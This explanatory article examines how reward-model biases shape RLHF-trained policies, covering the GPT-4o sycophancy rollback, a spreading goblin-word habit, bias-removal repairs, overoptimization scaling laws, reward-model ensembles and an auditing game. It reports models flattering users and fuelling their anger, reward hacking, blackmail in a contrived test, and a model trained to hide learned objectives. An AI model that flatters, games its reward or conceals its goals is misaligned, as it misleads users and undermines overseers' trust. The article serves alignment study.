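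Faulty behavior often comes from the reward model and the starting model together. Suppose flattery adds 0.2 points to a response's score and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. In the formula for the best policy, this multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. A starting model that flatters in 0.1 percent of responses would rise to 0.7 percent, while one that starts at 10 percent would rise to 45 percent. The reward model is equally faulty in both cases, but a developer is likely to notice only in the second. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates such "rich-get-richer" effects with a simple simulation.

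### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

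In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its May 2 follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the rewards in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

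OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the signal from user ratings scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.4 points lower than the candid one's. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes it 0.2 points higher. Training would then favor flattery, although neither signal has changed. A developer who examined only the primary signal would find that it still penalizes flattery.

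The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on its standard evaluation sets and then A/B tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No test that counted toward the release decision specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

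One weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them, and the flattery then improves the test result. The testers' vague unease was useful because it didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI inferred the cause mainly from what it had changed. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Testing the changes one at a time hadn't shown this either, since each had looked beneficial. Three changes can be combined in seven ways, counting each change alone, and testing them one at a time covers only three of those.

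OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the new reward by retraining the update without it and measuring sycophancy again. Neither account reports such a run. The explanation is plausible, partly because other research has found that people sometimes prefer sycophantic responses. But the published evidence doesn't show how much of the problem came from user ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. Those steps would help catch the same fault if it recurred, but they wouldn't show which reward had caused it.

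### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

A year later, OpenAI published a more complete investigation of a sillier problem in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

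With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

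OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures.

OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from a scalar reward model or from a language-model judge with written instructions, so the case isn't evidence about scalar models in particular. The same comparison would still work on a scalar model, because it requires only responses and their scores.

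The comparison is also limited because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the response would separate the two effects, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The distinction matters less for explaining why goblins spread, since training would reinforce the word either way.

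The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common without them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training, found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both, and concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which a model's responses become examples for later supervised fine-tuning and teach the habit again. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

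OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions. Turning off a faulty reward doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, or what the model's responses have added to later training data.

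Filtering the training data may not be enough either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the example responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts didn't. So if a behavior continues after developers remove a suspected cause, they can't rule that cause out, because the remaining data may produce the same behavior.

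Goblins were also unusually easy to trace because software can count how often a word appears. Flattery has no single word to search for, so a reward that slightly favored it would probably take longer to find.

A more general method would measure how strongly each part of training increases or decreases a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called trait selection decomposition. It is meant to help researchers compare and test explanations of why traits spread, which are now mostly qualitative. The team reports verifying it on several training pipelines. If it works as intended on large production runs, developers could compare possible causes, such as a user-feedback reward and a personality reward, on one scale. They would still have to work out what each reward favored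 in the responses.

### Removing a bias from the hidden state

Once developers know that a reward model is at fault, they can retrain it, as He and colleagues did with pairs whose rejected responses contained known shortcuts. Retraining requires new data and another training run for each set of faults. It takes less work to find and remove the direction in the hidden state that represents the bias.

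Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on a language model called DeBERTa. To find a direction, they average the last token's hidden state over responses that have a property, subtract the average over responses that don't, and scale the result to length 1. If p is that direction, the repair replaces each hidden state h with:

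h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. When α is 1, h has no component left along p, so the property can no longer affect the score through that direction.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one for correctness and one for directness, and the reward head's weights are (1, 0.5). A correct but hedged answer with hidden state (3, −4) scores 3 − 2 = 1. A wrong but direct answer with hidden state (1.5, 1) scores higher, at 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Removing the directness direction, (0, 1), from both hidden states leaves (3, 0) and (1.5, 0), so the correct answer now scores 3 and the wrong one 1.5.

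Real reward models have penalized correct answers for expressing uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some responses to questions with known answers. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy trained on such scores could learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

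After the repair, the average penalty for hedging was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model. The models' preferences also became more sensible. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer over the hedged one at least 98 percent of the time, whether or not it could pick out that answer among the alternatives. After the repair, it preferred the direct version 65 percent of the time when it could pick out the answer and 34 percent of the time when it could not.

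### Newer models that penalize length

To test for length bias, the researchers took school math problems and compared wrong solutions with short and long correct ones. The wrong solutions and the short correct ones averaged under 200 words, and the long correct ones averaged 477. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model chose the correct solution.

| Reward model | Short correct | Long correct | Short, after repair | Long, after repair |
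|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model showed the familiar bias toward long answers. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for length. However, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, and any mistakes it added may explain some of the penalty.

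The repair narrowed the gap in every model, although the change for the last one wasn't statistically significant. It couldn't make the DeBERTa model able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which it had never been able to do. When the correct answer was short, that model chose it about half the time, no better than chance. Without its preference for length, its accuracy fell to chance when the correct answer was long too.

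On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27, possibly because longer responses to those prompts were often better. A developer who relied on this correlation might have penalized length further and made the overcorrection worse. The repair slightly raised the correlation, to 0.31.

Choosing α also takes care. The researchers had the reward models rate answers followed by a statement of low, medium or high confidence, then measured the correlation between the confidence level each model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, removing the confidence directions with α at 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but at 1.5 it fell to almost zero. For the Llama-based one, an α of 1 lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the repair removed some of the useful information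 in that model's preference for confidence.

The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. Average scores on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length repair and stayed at 70.1 after the hedging repair. The method also reduced some models' tendency to favor an answer because of its position in a list of options.

### Biases that resist removal

Removing a bias's direction from the hidden state works badly when that direction overlaps with the direction of something useful. Suppose again that the reward head's weights are (1, 0.5), that being correct moves the hidden state by (1, 0), and that agreeing with the user moves it by (0.6, 0.8). Each adds 1 point to the score. Removing the agreement direction eliminates the point for agreement, but it also changes the shift for correctness to (0.64, −0.48), which adds only 0.4 points.

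Fein and colleagues found a similar trade-off with sycophancy. They added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model got right without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing the agreement direction often reduced this, but it also made the models favor correct suggestions less often. On one set of tasks, the rate at which the larger Qwen-based Skywork model favored wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. On questions it would otherwise have missed, the rate at which it favored correct suggestions fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent.

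The other resistant bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more likely one language model was to produce a response than others, then compared this with the response's score. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but some were much higher. All five reward models had their strongest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranging from 0.18 to 0.37. They may reward a familiar style, but the measure doesn't hold quality constant, so responses in this style may also often be better.

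No policy was trained on the repaired scores. In the closest test, a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each math problem, and each reward model picked the best. Average accuracy across the five reward models rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while the other four changed by 0.2 points or less. The test can't show what a policy would learn from the repaired scores over many rounds of training, because picking among finished responses doesn't change the model that writes them.

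### Editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change the reward head instead of the hidden state. For a linear reward head, the two operations are mathematically the same. Because the score is w · h, removing p from every hidden state has the same effect as removing it from the weights:

w · (h − α(p · h)p) = (w − α(w · p)p) · h

The methods differ in how they choose what to remove. Liu and colleagues use the reward model's own mistakes. For each of the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst, they collect pairs in which it scores a flawed response above a good one, then average the difference between the two hidden states to get a direction. They remove all of these directions from the reward head together. The method needs a small set of examples and no retraining.

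The examples come from RewardHackBench, which He and colleagues also used. It contains 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and cover general topics.

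Eight open scalar reward models scored the good response above the flawed one in 68 to 84 percent of test pairs, but all of them did poorly on at least one kind of flaw. When the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the good response higher only 21 percent of the time, which fits the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion.

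Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than the better of two retrained versions. Their results for individual models average about 24 points. They also state that accuracy on the other flaws rose for all eight models, but in their table it fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them. The improvement on targeted flaws is large enough that these discrepancies don't change the overall result, but the claim of no side effects is too strong.

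For every model, the chosen α was above 1. The edit multiplies the reward head's response to a removed direction by 1 − α, so any value above 1 reverses the response's sign. For RM-Mistral-7B, α was 2.5, which turns a bonus of 1 point into a penalty of 1.5. This may be the best setting for the benchmark, where those directions are associated with flawed responses. On other prompts, it could cause the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found with length.

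The edits also improved average scores on the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, for seven of the eight models, which is some evidence that the edits help on other tasks. However, the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so these scores probably overstate the benefit on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

To see what they had removed, the researchers separated a general style direction, associated with length and polish, from the rest of each direction. Removing only style lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. A developer who blamed polished style and removed only that would therefore not have improved accuracy. The full edit can work even when no one can say exactly what it corrects.

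Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with the edited reward models, and they list this among the limitations of their work.

### Training a policy on a repaired reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can redirect a policy toward another, which is a reason to doubt repairs that developers have tested only on a reward model. In one experiment, they added a length penalty while training a policy with the GRPO algorithm. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

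Penalizing one flaw can lead a policy to exploit another. Suppose a policy can gain 1 point by padding its answers, 0.6 by dropping caveats and 0.3 by checking facts. Once a developer penalizes padding, dropping caveats earns the most, twice as much as checking facts. A length penalty may even encourage dropping caveats directly, because caveats make answers longer.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a repair that succeeds, one that swaps one bias for another and one that overcorrects can produce identical results on every score computed from the test responses, even if the developer knows the true quality of each response. Suppose that all the correct answers in a test set are confident and all the wrong ones are hedged. A reward model that rewards correctness could then give each response the same score as a model that rewards confidence. The two models' scores would differ on confident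 wrong answers, which the test set doesn't contain but a policy might learn to produce.

Adding confident wrong answers to the test set would distinguish those two reward models, but a developer has to think of including them. Training a policy is a broader test because the policy may produce responses that nobody thought to include. To check a length penalty, a developer would train one policy with it and one without, then compare the accuracy and confidence of their responses as well as the length. That takes two training runs, while editing a reward head takes none, which probably helps explain why researchers often stop at benchmarks.

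## Whether an unexplained reward model can be trusted

Developers seldom know why a reward model gives the scores it does, and many would say they don't need to know as long as they test it. On this view, a reward model that picks the better response in comparisons outside its training data has learned what people prefer. If those comparisons resemble what the policy will write, the scores will stay accurate during training. If the policy writes something unfamiliar, several separately trained reward models will score it differently, which will alert the developer.

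The argument is worth taking seriously because people come to trust most complicated machines by testing them. Researchers have measured how far each of its claims holds.

### What a benchmark score measures

*RewardBench* (2024) gave developers a common test for reward models. Its pairs of better and worse responses cover chat, reasoning and safety, and some differ in a way anyone can check, such as a correct program and a buggy one. By late 2024 the best models scored well over 90 percent, which made them hard to tell apart on this test.

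*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Nearly all of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. This format alone lowers scores. A model that rates the good response above any one bad response 90 percent of the time would rate it above all three only 73 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent.

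About 70 percent of the prompts are questions from real users that earlier tests had not included. If a benchmark reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished policies, its scores might predict results on those tests without measuring anything more general.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer | Leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A response without factual errors | 84.6 |
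| Precise instructions | 160 | A response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing, whichever is appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any right answer over any wrong one | 81.2 |

The Ties prompts have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is four times the gap between "green" and "brown", so a policy would gain more by switching from green to red than from brown to green. The benchmark therefore also checks that right answers score closer to one another than to wrong answers.

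Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with an average of 84.1. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed it as the best scalar model in its comparison. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version trained on 40 million preference pairs averages 96.0 on RM-Bench.

Yet Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that this leading model rewards triple spaces and invented quotations. Fein and colleagues found that, between two versions of the same wrong answer, it gives a higher score to the one that sounds certain. A benchmark can reveal such tendencies only if it includes pairs that differ in those ways.

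### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be, including in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including math, coding and general knowledge. The results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, so a high RewardBench 2 score is good evidence that a reward model can choose well among an ordinary language model's responses.

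A reward model's benchmark score is weaker evidence of how well the model will work in reinforcement learning. The team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that were about equally good. These policies came close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization had achieved with the same preference data.

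Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These reward models started from a different model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

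*R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of the same policy, each with a different generative reward model. The two reward models had done about equally well on benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed. These were not scalar models, but the benchmarks used to test them compare responses in the same way as benchmarks for scalar models.

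A reward model's accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it performs, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order does little harm if the policy almost never writes them, but overrating a kind of bad response it writes often could ruin the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by how much harm they are expected to do in training. The weighted measure usually predicts a policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

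### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found another reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy also learns from the distances between them. Suppose a policy answers a question in four ways, and two reward models score the answers as follows:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
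|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 45% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs of answers correctly, and the other gets one pair wrong. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, and a training step changes that number in proportion to:

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

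π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) is its score. The accurate model's average score is about 0.507, so the push toward the good answer is 0.1 × 0.0135, or 0.00135. The less accurate model's average is 0.145, so its push is 0.1 × 0.855, or 0.0855, which is 63 times as strong. The accurate model's largest gap separates gibberish from everything else, but the policy already avoids gibberish.

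Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, weighted by how often the policy writes the response. They prove that when the variance is low, a policy improves slowly no matter how accurate the reward model is. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one would raise the variance, so they put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

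In their main experiment, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixes of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from a standard dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the large model's scores together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset |
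|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The large model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy learned more slowly from the squeezed model than from less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in the true score was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they are more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a measure of its usual size.

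A developer can see when a policy is learning slowly, so that failure is less dangerous than the one in the last two columns of the table. The model trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the three trained models on the dataset but the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. Razin and colleagues report that such models were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

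### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model can be tested on the policy's responses from before training, but training changes those responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of what happens as responses are optimized for a reward model's score. Having people judge responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used 90 percent of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses for a proxy's score and checked them against the gold score.

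In each case, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers fitted a formula for each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the responses improve at first, and β sets how soon the improvement reverses.

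For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. When d reaches 4, the gold score has fallen to 0.8, the same as when d was 1, but that would take about 24 million responses per prompt. Generating that many is impractical, so best-of-n selection avoids the worst of the decline in practice. Choosing among 16 responses, as in Malik and colleagues' test, gives a d of only about 1.4, which may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted those results so well.

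Reinforcement learning has no such protection, because each step starts from a policy that earlier steps have changed. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148.

A proxy reward model doesn't change while a policy trains against it, so its accuracy on held-out comparisons stays the same. Yet training against it improves the policy at first and damages it later.

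Random error in the scores can't alone explain the decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, and the two vary equally. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, responses that score 2 points above average are 1 point better on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimization still helps. For the gold score to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Longer responses might always be better in the training data but stop being better once they become very long. An ordinary held-out test can't detect this change because its responses resemble the training data.

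Some findings support relying on tests. The formula for best-of-n, which the team chose using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal held-out loss, the error that training minimizes, withstand optimization equally well whatever their size. A developer who could measure true quality at a few points might therefore predict when to stop optimizing without an explanation of the scores.

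But measuring true quality is expensive, and the gold model was only a stand-in for it. If both reward models scored flattery highly, a policy could become more flattering without its gold score falling. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not apply to policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### How much more data would help

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes.

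Collecting more comparisons raises the best possible gain, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model this gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and so raises the best possible gain by only about 41 percent. The formula also suggests not allowing a divergence much larger than log M, since that adds risk without raising the best possible gain.

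In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99 percent of the variation for the smallest reward models. Log M fitted the results for those models almost as well, so the square root is not firmly established, but M and √M fitted much worse. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

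A developer can also relax the KL penalty too far. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm from a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Under the formula for the best policy, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its relative odds by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by about 485 million when β is 0.05.

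Developers can best defend their reliance on testing by continuing to test as the policy changes. They can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this in k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, assuming that each round goes as well as the first. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. But new comparisons can't correct a preference that the labelers share with the reward model. In the GPT-4o episode, for example, users' approval made a flattering update look good.

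### Combining several reward models

Because people can't judge every response during training, developers might use disagreement between reward models as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

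Suppose four of five reward models give a response 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.5 points. The first response ranks higher if we use only the fifth model's score or the average of all five, which is 2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 1.5 to 1, or if we subtract half the variance from the average. The first response's scores have a variance of 4, so its result falls to 0, while the second's stays at 1.5.

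The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, except that in some of them the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n selection, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization even at 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent when a quarter were flipped.

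Coste and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also limited how much the policy improved. They got these results without knowing why any model gave its scores.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of their scores, so one model in an ensemble of five might score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centered near zero.

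Those researchers also tested ensembles on human comparisons. Their most varied ensembles combined reward models whose underlying language models had been pretrained separately. The summaries these ensembles chose beat the starting policy's output 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and 85.3 percent for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so these figures may be too high. A separate language-model judge also favored ensembles but detected more reward hacking.

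### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. In their data on helpful chat responses, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, about half of the responses were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

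The researchers suggest that reward models in an ensemble disagree mainly about close comparisons and can make the same confident error about responses far from their training data. If so, their disagreement is least informative when developers need it most, after a policy has moved furthest from that data.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the reward models' errors are unbiased and independent, adding more models brings the policy's performance toward what the true reward would give, but shared errors remain. With five models, independent errors of typically 1 point shrink to about 0.45 points in the average, while a shared error of 1 point stays at 1.

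Reward models seem likely to share errors. In Christian and colleagues' rankings of everyday things and concepts, two reward models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with people. Grouping reward models built on different language models should help, since a group built only on Llama could share Llama's preference for "freedom" over "love".

Running several large reward models also takes a lot of computation. Duan and colleagues instead build uncertainty estimates into a single model and report less overoptimization than with standard reward models. But the model still learns those estimates from one set of preference data.

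Disagreement among reward models can show that a response is doubtful, but not why. One of five models might give a tax answer a low score because of a wrong deadline or an unusual layout, and the spread of scores would look the same. A developer can use the spread to discourage the policy from producing such responses, but needs to know the reason for the low score to decide which model to fix.

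### An audit for hidden biases

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested whether researchers could discover what a language model had secretly learned to pursue. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and was then trained to hide them. For example, it believed that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and that they penalize a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin.

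Such biases are hard to find with a general benchmark. The chocolate bias might appear only when someone asks for a recipe, and a tester who didn't think to ask for one could run thousands of other prompts without seeing it.

*Diff Mining* (2026) later compared the predictions of a fine-tuned model with those of an earlier version to find the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. These included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", and "AI" fits the common theme of all 52 beliefs. The method needed no list of suspected biases, but it needed the predictions of both versions.

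A word like "chocolate" shows only where to look, so someone still has to request recipes and compare the results to learn what the model believes. The model in the game was also a policy with invented beliefs about reward models, so the result doesn't show that the method would find faults in a real reward model. Developers could still try the method on a policy before and after reinforcement learning to see which words a reward had encouraged.

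### Who can inspect a reward model

Much of this research requires more access than a published benchmark score provides.

| What an outsider has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Published benchmark results | Comparing accuracy on a fixed set of prompts |
| Scores for any text they submit | Editing responses, searching for biases and fitting rubrics |
| Preference data | Checking which features go with people's choices |
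| The policy before and after training | Finding the words and habits that training encouraged |
| The reward model's weights | Tracing scores through the network and changing its activations |

Fein, Christian, Nadaf and colleagues studied reward models that anyone can download. The public learns about the leading laboratories' own reward models mainly from the laboratories themselves. OpenAI, for example, applied its rubric-writing method to its own reward models, and in its account of the GPT-4o update it described the reward signals without giving their weights. When Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments, they used an open model as the gold standard in place of OpenAI's closed one.

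Access to the weights would allow the most thorough inspection, but the methods for inspecting them are immature. Nadaf calls research on the internal workings of reward models almost nonexistent compared with the many tests of their behavior, and his own results show that a component's contribution to a score can easily mislead. For now, an outside auditor would probably learn more from being able to score any text than from having the weights. A laboratory could let selected auditors do this without releasing the weights or the preference data.

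### What an explanation adds to a test

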